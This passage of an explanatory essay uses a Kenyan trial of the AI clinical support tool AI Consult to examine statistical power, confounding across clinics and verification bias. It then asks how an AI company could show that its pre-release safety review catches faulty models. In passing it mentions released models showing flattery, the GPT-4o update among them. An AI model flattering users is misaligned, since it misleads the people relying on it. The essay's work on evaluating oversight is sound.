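The differences in the first three rows are clear, but those in the last three could be due to chance. One explanation is that many errors make no difference to the patient within two weeks. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, but only about 4% of the patients Penda reached by phone said they were not feeling better. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people in primary care have conditions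 that clear up without much treatment, so better reasoning may change their outcomes only slightly.

Outcomes that patients report also have problems. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. Korom and colleagues think the difference reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. A hospital that judged its prescribing by how few patients went elsewhere could reward unnecessary antibiotics.

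The other explanation is that the trial was too small. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 80% power to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would be a remarkable effect. If AI Consult reduced failures by 16%, the same proportion by which diagnostic errors fell in the earlier study, a trial of this size would have had only about a 15% chance of a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would have required roughly 90,000 patients.

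Clinicians without the tool did slightly better in the raw percentages, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The published result is therefore compatible with a useful benefit.

An adjustment can reverse a result in this way if one group has more patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by a sixth at both clinics but appears to increase them overall:

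| | With the tool | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic B | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 72 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The trial's two groups were also split unevenly across clinics. The Kawangware clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. The researchers had randomised clinicians across the whole network, and clinicians see different numbers of patients at different clinics.

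The difference between the groups may also be smaller than the tool's full effect. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could pass on what they had learned. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the group without AI Consult may recently have spent weeks using it. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool gradually made fewer decisions that triggered a red response, and that habit could have lasted into the trial.

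The evidence on safety is limited for the same reason. The trial's summary calls the tool "safe", and reviewers did not attribute any of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to it. But in the groups compared, there were only 14 such events with the tool and 17 without. The confidence interval extends from 70% lower odds to 94% higher, so the trial can't rule out a substantial increase in serious harm. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting modest differences in such events would have required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

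### Evidence for a safety review before release

A company that reviews new AI models would find it harder than Penda to show that its review works, because it makes far fewer decisions. Suppose the company makes 12 releases a year, and one release in 50 would cause serious harm without safety review. Even if its review is useless, the company has a 78% chance of getting through a year without serious harm. To be 95% confident that the rate with review is below one in 50, it would need 149 harmless releases in a row. That would take more than 12 years, and by then both the models and the review would have changed.

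A randomised trial of safety review isn't realistic, because no responsible company would let half of its potentially dangerous models skip the review. A company has to rely on less direct evidence that its review works.

One source of evidence is a record of *near misses*, faults that could have caused harm but didn't. For each release that a review delays or stops, the company can write down the fault, which check found it, which earlier checks missed it, and why the fault might have caused harm. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 would belong in such a record. But a rise in near misses, say from four stopped releases one year to eight the next, could mean that the review improved or that the models got worse.

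Measuring a review process by the share of known faults it caught before release brings back verification bias. Staff closely examine the releases they stop, but a fault in an approved release is counted only if somebody notices it.

Penda's hidden responses suggest a better way to test a new check. A company can run the check on every release and record the result in advance, without letting it affect the decision. Months later, it can compare the results with the faults found since. This would have been reasonable for a check on flattery or forgetfulness, but it would be reckless for a check on whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because the company would have to ignore a warning that might be correct.

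The company can also put old faulty releases through its new process. It could mix the releases with the seven faults that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025 and 2026 with 20 that caused no known trouble, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which are which. The sound releases are needed because a process that blocks everything would catch all seven faults. Anthropic did something similar with a single case when it ran a broader set of tests on its instruction to keep replies short.

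Even catching all seven faults would be weak evidence, because the company could be 95% confident only that the process catches more than about 65% of such faults. The rate for future faults may be lower, since companies usually design a new process around the failures they remember. OpenAI added tests for flattery after the GPT-4o update, so catching that update now would prove little. A fairer test would use faults from other companies, or faults the designers had never heard about.

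The old conditions can also be hard to reproduce. Some of Anthropic's bugs were in the servers or the surrounding software, so the company would need to have kept those systems as well as the model. Reviewers may recognise a famous failure, which would make the test too easy.

An outside audit can test whether a company's own reviewers are too lenient. For example, in 2024 Penda's quality team examined 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 cases from the same version and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians had followed 67 of these at least in part, although follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

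Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the two reviews. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the quality team's standard, the probability of finding no harmful cases in a sample of that size would be about 1 in 3,000. The cases came from different months, so the tool or the patients may have changed, but a difference in standards is a more likely explanation.

The outside panel may have been wrong. It classed 37 of the recommendations as major safety concerns, and 10 of those came from a single doctor. The researchers reviewed the major concerns again and considered many of them matters of judgement. In most, the AI had failed to object to something the clinician had already written, but had not suggested anything dangerous itself. If only the major concerns count, the quality team had about an 8% chance of seeing none, so its result looks much less surprising. An audit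 of a release review would need to state in advance whether a safety test that fails to object to a bad model counts as an error.

The outside reviewers who joined OpenAI in late 2026 are examining models and safeguards, not measuring how often the company's release decisions are correct. To measure that, they would need a random sample of past decisions, including approvals, with the evidence available at the time and no information about what happened afterwards. They could then reach their own verdicts and compare them with OpenAI's. If OpenAI showed them only the releases it had stopped, they could check whether it had been too cautious, but not whether it had approved dangerous models.
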